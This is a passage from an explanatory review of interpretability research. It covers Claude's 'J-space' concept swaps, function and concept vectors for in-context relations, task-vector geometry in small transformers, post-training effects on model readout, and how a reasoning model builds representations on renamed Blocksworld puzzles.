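The small part therefore caused most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder acts mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. But holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept there, so Claude receives "spider" in one part and "ant" in the other. The 6% shows that Claude nearly always follows the J-space when the two parts conflict, but it doesn't show that the remainder would be useless without a conflict.

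A planned word can also affect more than one choice, both the rhyme and the word before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continues with a line that ends in "the coming fight". The lens finds "fight" at the start of that line, before Claude has written any of it. When "fight" is replaced with "light" at that point, the line ends in "morning light" instead.

### Repeat or switch

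One of the experiments involves a very simple strategy. Claude reads a record of past choices between A and B that ends in A. It also reads that the latest outcome made it either happy or sad, and is instructed to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and then answer with one letter. Claude answers A after a happy outcome and B after a sad one.

At the prompt's final full stop, the lens shows "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions mention both strategies, so Claude isn't just echoing the prompt. The researchers then replaced the directions for the strategy Claude had selected with those from the other version. Claude's answer flipped from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

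"Switch" leads to B only because the last choice was A, so a later computation has to combine the strategy with the record to produce a letter. Nanda finds the result particularly compelling because he sees no good reason for the model to represent "switch" at a full stop unless a later step uses it. A further check would be to run the same swap on a record that ends in B, where "switch" should produce A. If it did, that would rule out the possibility that the direction simply stands for one of the letters in this prompt.

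The experiment's strongest evidence is for the second of the four requirements for borrowing a strategy, that later computations use the encoding. It provides less evidence about selection, because the prompt names both strategies and Claude doesn't have to think of either.

### Flexible and automatic use

Some computations that depend on a concept don't read it from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question.

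| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

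The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, but Claude used it there for only some of them. Claude must get the language from somewhere else to continue the text.

Claude tracks the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it, but this count enters the J-space only for some tasks. When Claude was just continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and an intervention designed to change counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the intervention changed the answer from F to S.

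Dehaene and Naccache call this a neat demonstration of information passing from automatic to flexible use on demand. They also point out that the J-space may poorly reflect automatic processing. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the digit-carrying method taught in school, not the two paths it had used.

The same internal concept can help Claude say a word in one computation and avoid saying it in another. Researchers showed this with a test from psychology that sets a habitual response against a deliberate one. They gave Claude sentences that imply a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to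 say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing another country from those layers instead caused far fewer mistakes. Removing "France" from the late layers made Claude less likely to say it under either instruction.

### What survives without the J-space

Each swap changed a concept chosen for one task. To test more broadly what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position, across bands of layers that varied in width. They kept the directions for the words Claude was most likely to produce next, to avoid blocking the answer directly.

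Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence was grammatical. It did much worse at completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, answering trivia questions, translating, summarising and writing sonnets. On these tasks it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 in its normal state. On questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, its accuracy fell to near zero.

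Analogies matter most here because they require a model to find a relation in one pair and apply it to another. Picking the odd one out also requires comparing items, but the answer appears in the prompt. The answer to a multiple-choice question does too, which may explain why those questions survived and trivia questions didn't, though both depend on recalled facts.

Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space, so it is hard to tell in advance which tasks are flexible and which are automatic. They suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then automatic tasks would survive its removal by definition. The more informative finding is that the tasks Claude failed after the removal mostly required it to work something out and then use the result.

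The loss hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Once an intermediate result such as "21" is in the text, later computations can read it from there, so the model doesn't have to hold it in the J-space while it works on the next step. Long reasoning may also change how a model represents the problem, but storing intermediate steps in the text is enough to explain this result.

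Claude seems able to hold only a limited number of concepts at once without writing them down. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Claude could hold two concepts in mind while copying a sentence with little trouble. But when one of its two tasks was a sum, the answer appeared in the J-space in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when Claude had only the sum to do. A plan with many parts could exceed these limits unless the model writes some of the parts down. However, the lens may miss concepts, so the true capacity could be larger.

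Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting an experiment in which people or animals learn to link two stimuli across a short delay. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the Jacobian lens, proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when several words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. The J-space may therefore help to keep a condition available until it matters, which is necessary for a plan with a delayed step.

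### Concepts without a one-word name

The lens has one direction per token, but many concepts take more than one token. It shows "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". To partly fix this, the researchers asked Claude to write passages that lead up to a given word, then used the activations just before the word to find a direction for it. Swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The method worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it requires a list of words prepared in advance, and it sometimes shows the answer before the steps that lead to it.

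It is also unclear whether the J-space is one system. In the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness and welfare accept that Claude can use some of its representations much more flexibly than others. But they think each representation might reach later computations by its own route. Some might be available mainly for arithmetic, for instance, and others mainly for creative writing. In that case, a concept learned in one kind of task would not automatically be available in another.

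Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of shared mechanisms. The next feed-forward layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and certain attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, specialise in passing these vectors on. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, Claude's success rate at reporting a concept inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of other heads did not cause a similar drop. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens selects directions that influence the output, so one would expect them to have large effects inside the model even if they had little else in common.

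The lens's greatest limitation for studying strategies is that it lists words without the relations between them. On the fortress story it might show "army", "divide" and "fortress", but it couldn't show who divides what, or that the mines play the same part as the healthy tissue around the tumour. Gurnee and colleagues say Claude may well bind concepts together in ways the lens can't detect. Other researchers have looked for function vectors, which represent a relation itself. The swap experiments deal with single facts, short sums, a rhyme and a choice between two named options, and none replaces one plan of several dependent steps with another.

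## How a model identifies the relation or rule that applies

Swaps in the J-space show that Claude can use one representation of France to answer several questions, but the relation is stated in each question. To complete "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" with "dirty", a model has to infer from two examples that it should give opposites, and apply this to a new word. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the model must represent the relation in its activations. Researchers have found vectors that make a model apply a particular relation, but these are mostly different from the vectors that represent the relation most abstractly.

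### Extracting a function vector

In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson found that when different prompts involve the same task, a model's internal states share a component, the task vector. Luo and colleagues later copied such vectors between text and images. In 2024, Todd and colleagues traced the task information to individual attention heads and combined the outputs of a few into a function vector. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), function vectors tend to emerge in the middle layers and change little when the prompt varies. Adding a function vector to the model's activations can trigger the same function in a different context.

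Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, use activation patching to find the heads. They run clean prompts like the one above and record each head's average output at the last token. Then they run a corrupted prompt, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", whose examples no longer share a relation. They replace one head's output with its average from the clean runs and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. For a head a, a corrupted prompt p̃ and the correct answer y, the causal effect is

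CIE(a) = P(y | p̃, a := ā) − P(y | p̃)

where ā is the head's average output on clean prompts. If "dirty" had a probability of 3% on the corrupted prompt and 15% after the replacement, the head's effect would be 0.12. The researchers average this effect over many prompts, rank the heads by it, and add up the outputs of the top K:

FV = Σ a, summed over the K heads with the largest average effect

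Most heads have an effect close to zero. In the later steering experiments, summing one to five heads worked best, although the largest Llama model tested has 5,120 heads.

### One relation in three formats

A function vector might represent only the relation, or also how the prompt presents it. To find out which, Opiełka and colleagues tested seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and English multiple-choice questions. The researchers ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion.

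For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Yet in the larger Llama model, vectors from prompts in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vectors therefore depended more on the format than on the relation. They still grouped by format when the model answered multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't fully explain the difference.

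To find a more abstract representation, the researchers ranked the heads again, this time by how well their outputs distinguished relations rather than by their effect on the answer. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs. They labeled each pair 1 if the two prompts illustrated the same relation, whatever their format, and 0 otherwise. A head's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and these labels. A head scores highly if its outputs are alike for antonyms in English, in French and in multiple-choice questions, but different for antonyms and plurals. The researchers call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

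The two rankings pick out mostly different heads, though in similar layers. The table shows how many heads the rankings share.

| Model | Among the top 5 | Among the top 20 | Among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The separation is less complete further down the rankings. Opiełka and colleagues found six heads in common between two sets of 100 from Llama 3.1 70B, while two random sets of that size would share about two.

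### Three vectors for "salty"

To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts with conflicting examples. One prompt contains three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B follows the more recent examples, assigning a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to the residual stream at the last token. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, for each set of antonym prompts the vector came from.

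| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| Open-ended, French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words such as "sucré" and "doux", and the bracket begins an answer such as "(d)". The function vectors therefore carry the format of their source prompts as well as the relation. Vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so both seem to carry, in part, a general signal for answering in a foreign language.

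The concept vectors promoted the same English words whatever their source. But in Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples made the Spanish antonym more likely, for example "muerto" ("dead") for "vivo" ("alive"). The vector seems to strengthen the instruction to give an opposite, while the rest of the prompt determines the language, much as in Claude's antonym circuit.

"Salty" is a favourable example because the researchers chose the number of heads and the intervention strength using antonym prompts. They also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, well beyond ordinary use. Across the relations, function vectors usually had the stronger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats, and almost no effect on prompts without examples. Concept vectors can strengthen a relation that the prompt already illustrates but apparently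 can't introduce one.

Function vectors are only partly tied to one format. Copying the output of a single head from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted English open-ended prompts raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 0.23. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was 0.02. The heads with the largest effects included several function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads. A head can therefore help with a relation in a second format even though its outputs in the two formats point in very different directions.

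### Whether the abstract representation matters

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models form abstract representations of relations but answer mainly using other, more format-specific components. To explain this, they suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation so that the function-vector heads can apply it, or might be a backup that normally does little.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, provide some evidence that models use concept-vector heads. They gave 17 models sequences with an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B and ordinary words stand for the letters. They then switched off heads in order of their function-vector or concept-vector ranking, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of random heads. For function-vector heads, the extra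 drop peaked at 42.6 percentage points, with 12.5% of all heads switched off. For concept-vector heads, it peaked at 20.7 points, with 19.5% switched off. Switching off concept-vector heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads in all 17 models.

The abstract representation therefore seems to help with this task, but less than the function-vector heads do. Part of the loss may come from function-vector heads that also rank fairly high for abstraction, since a group this large probably includes many of them. The task also involves patterns in a sequence rather than relations between words, so the heads may matter less for antonyms.

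Another test in the same study shows that a model can have information about a sequence's pattern and still do worse. Switching off 130 heads that attend to the sequence's repeated elements lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 5.5 points, yet a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of later concept-vector heads.

### A subspace that stays stable across formats

Other researchers have looked for a format-independent representation in the whole residual stream. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a factual relation, such as country to capital. They covered 34 relations and recorded the activations at layer 30 of 32. To find the directions that matter for the task, they computed

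C = HᵀY / n

where each row of H is the activation for one of n questions and the matching row of Y encodes the target. The leading directions of C are those along which the activations vary most closely with the target. Just 73 of the 4,096 dimensions accounted for 98% of this shared variation.

As in Yuan and Su's patching experiment, the researchers copied only the part of the activation that lies in this 73-dimensional subspace, from a run with good examples into a run without usable ones. This raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap to the 66.0% reached with good examples. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

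The subspace was also stable when the researchers rewrote the same examples as symbols, questions or full sentences. Across these formats, the average cosine similarity was 0.98 inside the subspace, 0.79 outside it and 0.89 for the full activation. This is compatible with the finding that function vectors from different formats are nearly perpendicular, because none of the rewritten prompts was multiple-choice and their full activations were already very similar.

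The main patching result also does not show whether the subspace represents the relation or the answer. Layer 30 is close to the output, and both runs use questions about the same item, so the copied activation might contain "Paris" as well as "capital of". A better test would copy the activation from a question about France into one about Japan. If the model then answered "Tokyo", the subspace would have to represent the relation.

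*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem for categories. It derives a vector from a few members of a category and adds it to the activations of Gemma-2-2B. This makes other members of the category more likely and non-members less likely, so the vector represents more than the examples it came from.

Tang and colleagues' method worked less well when the model had to infer from pairs such as "water → eau" that it should answer in French and not Spanish. A subspace of 92 dimensions closed 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for the full activation. At least for this rule, much of the useful information lay outside the subspace or depended on combining the subspace with the rest of the activation.

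### Familiar rules and new ones

A model could identify a rule by selecting one it learned in training or by working out a new one from the examples it is given. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on problems where these two methods give different answers. In one problem, the model reads a series of rolls of a biased die and predicts the next roll without being told which die it is.

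Suppose a model has been trained on two equally common dice. Die A shows a six 50% of the time and die B 10% of the time. After a single six, the probability that the die is A is 5/6, so the chance of another six is 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1, or about 43%. Then suppose someone rolls a new die that shows a six 30% of the time. After 100 rolls with 30 sixes, a model that can only choose between A and B will assign almost all the probability to A and predict a six with a probability of about 50%. A model that uses the share of rolls that were sixes will predict 30%.

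For familiar dice, the transformers represented something close to the first calculation. Their internal state was approximately

h ≈ μ + Σ βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is the average state, θₖ is the task vector for die k, and ν encodes the latest roll. The weights βₖ are never negative and add up to 1. They closely followed the probability of each die given the rolls so far, which in the example would be 5/6 and 1/6 after the first six. When the researchers set the weights to other values, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice.

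Models trained on many dice could also predict the rolls of new ones. They did this using a second subspace, nearly perpendicular to the task vectors, that encodes statistics of the sequence, such as how often each number has come up. Suppressing the task-vector subspace removed the entire benefit of seeing earlier rolls for familiar dice, but only 12% of it for new dice. Suppressing the second subspace removed 4% of the benefit for familiar dice and 96% for new ones. The results were similar for linear regression and for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before.

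Whether a model learned the second method depended on its training. Three common tasks made up 90% of the data, and up to 1,024 rare ones shared the remaining 10%. The models mostly relied on retrieval when there were few rare tasks and learned to generalise when there were many. In the experiment with sequences of symbols, increasing the number of rare tasks to as many as 256 did not cause this shift if each rare task kept the same share of the data. The models seem to learn a general method when individual tasks are too rare to memorise.

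The models learned to count, and counting works for every die. A new die differs from the old ones only in its probabilities, so the experiment tests whether a model can apply a known method to new values, not whether it can invent one. The account also has limits in small models. When the sequence contained nested brackets that the model had to match over long distances, its internal states did not settle into stable task vectors.

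Yan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 familiar tasks, such as antonyms and past tenses, and paired each with an unusual rule, such as capitalising the last letter of a word (cat → caT). For a familiar task, the internal state moved towards its task vector as the number of examples grew. With five candidate tasks, the one with the largest weight was correct no more often than chance after one example, but at least 97% of the time after four.

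With the unusual rules, the internal states stayed mostly outside the task-vector subspace in 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, in which even ordinary prose overlapped considerably with that subspace. The models could still follow some of these rules. Qwen2.5-7B correctly capitalised the last letter 53% of the time and repeated a word 73% of the time, compared with 60% to 97% on three familiar tasks.

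This is weaker evidence than the experiments with small transformers, because the researchers did not intervene on the pretrained models. The models had probably seen repeated words and odd capitals in training. The models' states for these patterns lay outside the space spanned by 12 chosen tasks, but the same might be true of any ordinary relation not among the 12. The results are compatible with a separate mechanism for new rules in large models, but they don't establish that one exists.

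### How later training changes the readout

A model's answer may also fail to reflect what the model represents because of how developers trained it to respond. Developers pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after this post-training, using d′ to measure how well a model's scores separate two classes. d′ is 0 at chance and negative when the scores rank the classes the wrong way round.

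In one test, models judged whether negated statements about geography were true, such as a statement that a city is not in a given country. Before post-training, a probe could separate true from false statements perfectly in all six models. But d′, a measure of how well a model's answers distinguish true from false statements, was −0.88 for Apertus and only 0.80 for OLMo 2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised it to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest possible value in the test, and to 3.36 for OLMo 2. The original models may have ignored the "not" and judged whether the city and the country belonged together. A probe trained on simple statements made this mistake on the negated ones.

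Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Simple word statistics and probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often did not. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by a further 0.34 on average, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse under all three wordings of the prompt.

To find where the change lay, Laubrock copied internal states between versions of the same model before and after fine-tuning. For the authorship judgments, swapping the states at the text itself had no effect at layer 16 in the two models tested, but swapping those at the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred the difference. Fine-tuning had therefore mainly changed how the model used its representation of the text at that depth. For negated statements in OLMo 2, however, copying the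 fine-tuned model's states at the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed the representation too.

Laubrock also directly tested whether training examples determine how a model uses what it represents. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data gave a d′ of 4.28 on other news texts, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. On short chat messages, the model trained on correct labels had a d′ of −0.58, though a probe could detect authorship with a d′ of 1.32.

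The cues that distinguish AI-written from human-written news tend to indicate the wrong author in these chats. Laubrock trained a probe for news authorship on the original model's representations and applied it to the chats, and it also ranked them in the wrong order. The fine-tuned model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. The model had learned to use information it already represented, but it applied the resulting rule to texts for which the rule was unsuitable.

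## How a model builds an abstract representation of a new problem

A model learns relations such as antonyms and capital cities well during training, so it needs only a few examples to identify the right one. Other problems give familiar words new roles, and the model has to infer from the rules what each word now stands for. Researchers study this by renaming everything in a simple puzzle.

### One puzzle in two wordings

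In Blocksworld, a standard test in AI planning, a hand rearranges blocks into stacks. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld that replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and a block on top of another "craves" it.

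Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on C and B on A. In the renamed version, C craves A, and the goal is that A craves C and B craves A. The same six steps solve both:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
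| 5 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

The prompt defines a renamed action only by its conditions and effects. The model may "attack" an object if "province" and "planet" are true of the object and "harmony" is true in general. Afterwards all three are false, and "pain" is true of the object. These are the rules for picking up a block. The block must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block.

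To see why the solution doesn't change, let the state s be the set of facts that are true at some point. An action a is allowed if s contains its preconditions, pre(a). It then deletes some facts and adds others:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Let ρ be a renaming that gives each word a different new name. Suppose action a turns state s into s′. Then ρ(s) contains the renamed preconditions ρ(pre(a)) exactly when s contains pre(a), and the renamed action turns ρ(s) into ρ(s′). Every legal step stays legal, so a plan that reached the goal still reaches it after renaming. The two versions differ only in their wording, whereas the fortress and tumour problems also differ slightly in structure.

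A conventional planning program works only with these sets, so renaming doesn't affect it, but renaming does affect language models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, and replaced more and more of the names with meaningless ones. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or illegal actions.

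### Accuracy depends on the replacement words

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, examined a model's internal representations as it worked on such puzzles. They chose QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles in the ordinary wording, using about 3,600 tokens of reasoning on average, and 35% in the original Mystery wording, using about 16,200. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 18%, and that of Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of QwQ, fell from 21% to zero. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model.

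The researchers also made another 14 full sets of replacement words. QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% when the four actions were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune" to 48% when they were "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask". Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words from a single domain, such as gardening or the law, are harder to separate from their usual meanings.

Some results from a few extra namings don't fit this explanation neatly. Cooking terms gave 27%, about the same as invented words like "flixate" and "grample", which gave 29%. If misleading meanings were the only obstacle, invented words should have been among the easiest. The model also has to keep track of what each word does, which may be hard whatever the word.

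One naming used random strings, so that "pick up" became "tltezi". QwQ solved 65% of these puzzles with only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, because it recognised Blocksworld and translated the strings back. The researchers infer that its training data contained some version of Mystery Blocksworld, and they left this naming out of their analysis of representations. They saw no such recognition in its reasoning under the other namings. However, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did worse with random strings than with unrelated words, solving 37.3% of puzzles compared with 52.8%.

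### How the new meanings form

Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked how QwQ represented an action word such as "attack" during its reasoning. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the activations at all mentions of the word in the preceding 100 tokens, across a batch of reasoning texts. This gives a vector rₐ for each action a at each layer.

Such a vector mixes the action's role with the ordinary meaning of the word and with everything else the text has in common. The researchers removed what the four actions of a naming share by subtracting their average, a step called centring:

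r̃ₐ = rₐ − ¼ Σ r_b, summed over the four actions b

They then averaged the centred vectors for the same action over all N namings:

r̄ₐ = (1/N) Σ r̃ₐ⁽ⁿ⁾, summed over the namings n

Suppose there are only two actions and two namings, and that the first number in each vector reflects the action's role and the second reflects the usual meaning of the word used for it. In one naming, "pick up" is (6, 9) and "put down" is (4, 3). Subtracting their average, (5, 6), gives a centred vector of (1, 3) for "pick up". In the other naming, the two actions are (3, 1) and (1, 5), so the centred vector for "pick up" is (1, −2). Averaging the two centred vectors gives (1, 0.5), which preserves the role and cancels most of the word's meaning.

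As QwQ reasoned, its vectors for the same action under different names became more similar. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, usually around when the model stopped examining single actions and began to chain them into plans. In the deeper layers, the vectors for "attack", "plant" and "whisper", which all stand for "pick up", formed one cluster, and the vectors for the other actions formed their own clusters.

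Meanwhile, vectors for different actions moved apart, which the researchers take as a sign that the model was learning to distinguish the actions. Part of this separation follows from centring the vectors. The four centred vectors sum to zero, so the more closely one of them points along the average for "pick up", the more the other three together must point away from it.

### What the base model adds

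Reasoning training does not seem to create this ability. When QwQ's base model read reasoning that QwQ had written, the base model's representations converged in much the same way, only a little more slowly. On its own, though, the base model solved none of the renamed puzzles, and its attempts averaged about 1,400 tokens, far short of the 7,000 at which QwQ's representations settle. Reasoning training may therefore help mainly by leading a model to write enough relevant text for the representations to form.

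Convergence is also not enough to solve the puzzles. The same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, but this model solved only 8% of the puzzles.

The model may not use this convergence to solve the problem. After 7,000 tokens, the vectors for "attack" and "plant" could have become alike simply because the text has used the two words in matching ways many times. The researchers had to change the new representations to find out whether the model relies on them.

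### Adding, replacing and subtracting the representations

In the steering experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ the refined representations early. They collected vectors late in its reasoning on 40 puzzles it had solved, then took 100 other puzzles and changed the activations at every mention of an action or condition between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. If h is the activation and v the refined vector for the same action, the new activation is

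h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

rescaled to the original length of h. The model then carried on reasoning. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 14 namings, in percentage points.

| Layer | Vectors from the same naming | Vectors averaged across namings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Vectors averaged across namings did better than vectors from the same naming at every layer in the table, even though the averages came mostly from other words. This suggests that the useful part of the vectors represents the action's role.

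These effects are small. Only three of the eight were statistically significant (both at layer 20 and the cross-naming one at layer 40), and none would remain significant after the usual correction for running eight tests. Accuracy rose much more for some namings. With the original Mystery words, it rose by 10 points using vectors from the same naming and by 11 using the averaged ones. But these figures come from whichever of the four layers worked best for that naming, which exaggerates the gains. Even at the best layer, the gains from averaged vectors were 3 points or less for half of the namings.

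In the controls, even steering with random vectors improved accuracy in the first ten layers. The researchers think that noise there disrupts the misleading everyday meanings of the words, which would fit QwQ's difficulty with gardening terms. Because random vectors also help, a gain from steering in those layers is only weak evidence about the refined representations.

The researchers also deliberately gave vectors to the wrong actions, so that "pick up" might receive the vector for "stack". In the middle layers, these mismatched vectors lowered accuracy, as expected if the model uses the vectors to tell the actions apart. Surprisingly, from about layer 30 they raised accuracy, roughly as much as correct vectors from the same naming did. This test covered fewer namings and layers, but its results make layer 20 the best evidence that the match between vector and action matters. They also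 make the gains in later layers hard to interpret.

The second experiment completely replaced the activations at every mention of an action or condition between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. Each replacement was a "symbolic" vector, equal to the overall mean plus 10 or 20 times the cross-naming vector for that action or condition. If QwQ needed the original words, its performance should have dropped sharply.

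QwQ kept reasonable accuracy with the symbolic vectors, but it also did so when a single vector replaced all the actions, so retained accuracy alone proves little. The model can recover from the intervention because the rules remain in the prompt and it has thousands of tokens left to generate. The researchers therefore compared symbolic vectors placed on the right actions with the same vectors placed on the wrong ones. Accuracy was consistently higher when the vectors were on the right actions, so the model does use the role that each vector encodes.

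In the third experiment, they subtracted the refined vectors over the same stretch of text, starting at layer 10. Any large subtraction can damage a model, so they again subtracted vectors belonging to other actions as a control. Subtracting the correct vectors reduced performance by 2.3 points more than the control did when the subtraction ended at layer 20, and by 2.9 points more when it ended at layer 30, with standard errors of about one point.

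All three experiments agree, so the refined representations probably help QwQ solve the puzzles, but it is harder to say how much. The interventions could easily underestimate the effect, because they covered only one or two thousand tokens of a text that often ran to more than 15,000 and used one fixed vector per action. They also don't show that these representations account for most of the gap between QwQ and models that cannot reason at length.

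### Representations that a model builds but does not use

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a new representation is mostly "inert", the paper's term for information that a model encodes but doesn't use. The researchers placed unrelated words on the squares of a grid and gave open models a random walk across it, written as a list of words. After enough steps, the models' vectors mirrored the grid, with neighbouring words close together.

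The researchers then added examples that paired a word with the one two squares below it, and asked for the partner of another word. The models got about 40% right on the smallest grid and generally did worse on the larger one. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so learning the rule was not the main problem. The models mostly failed to use the representation of the grid they had formed during the walk, and the vectors for the words in the examples reflected the grid less well than the vectors for the same words during the walk.

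Written reasoning helped only partly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 could often apply such a rule when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost always right when the prompt described the grid. Mystery Blocksworld is easier in this respect because the prompt states the rules, and a model can write down what it concludes about each action and reread it later.

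Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found a similar gap in DeepSeek-R1. They trained a small model to invent names that make planners fail. On Blocksworld, R1 succeeded 89% of the time with ordinary names, 56% with random English words, and 33% with the invented names. On a task of fetching a key to open a door, the rates were 83%, 73% and 14%.

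They then showed R1 the renamed version of a third task, walking to an object, and asked it only to work out what each name meant. It recovered most of the meanings, even for the names it had most often failed to work out before, and it planned well once its translations replaced the names. R1 could therefore understand the problem, but not reliably while also trying to solve it. Asking for a translation first works much like the hint Gick and Holyoak gave their students.

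### How well current models do

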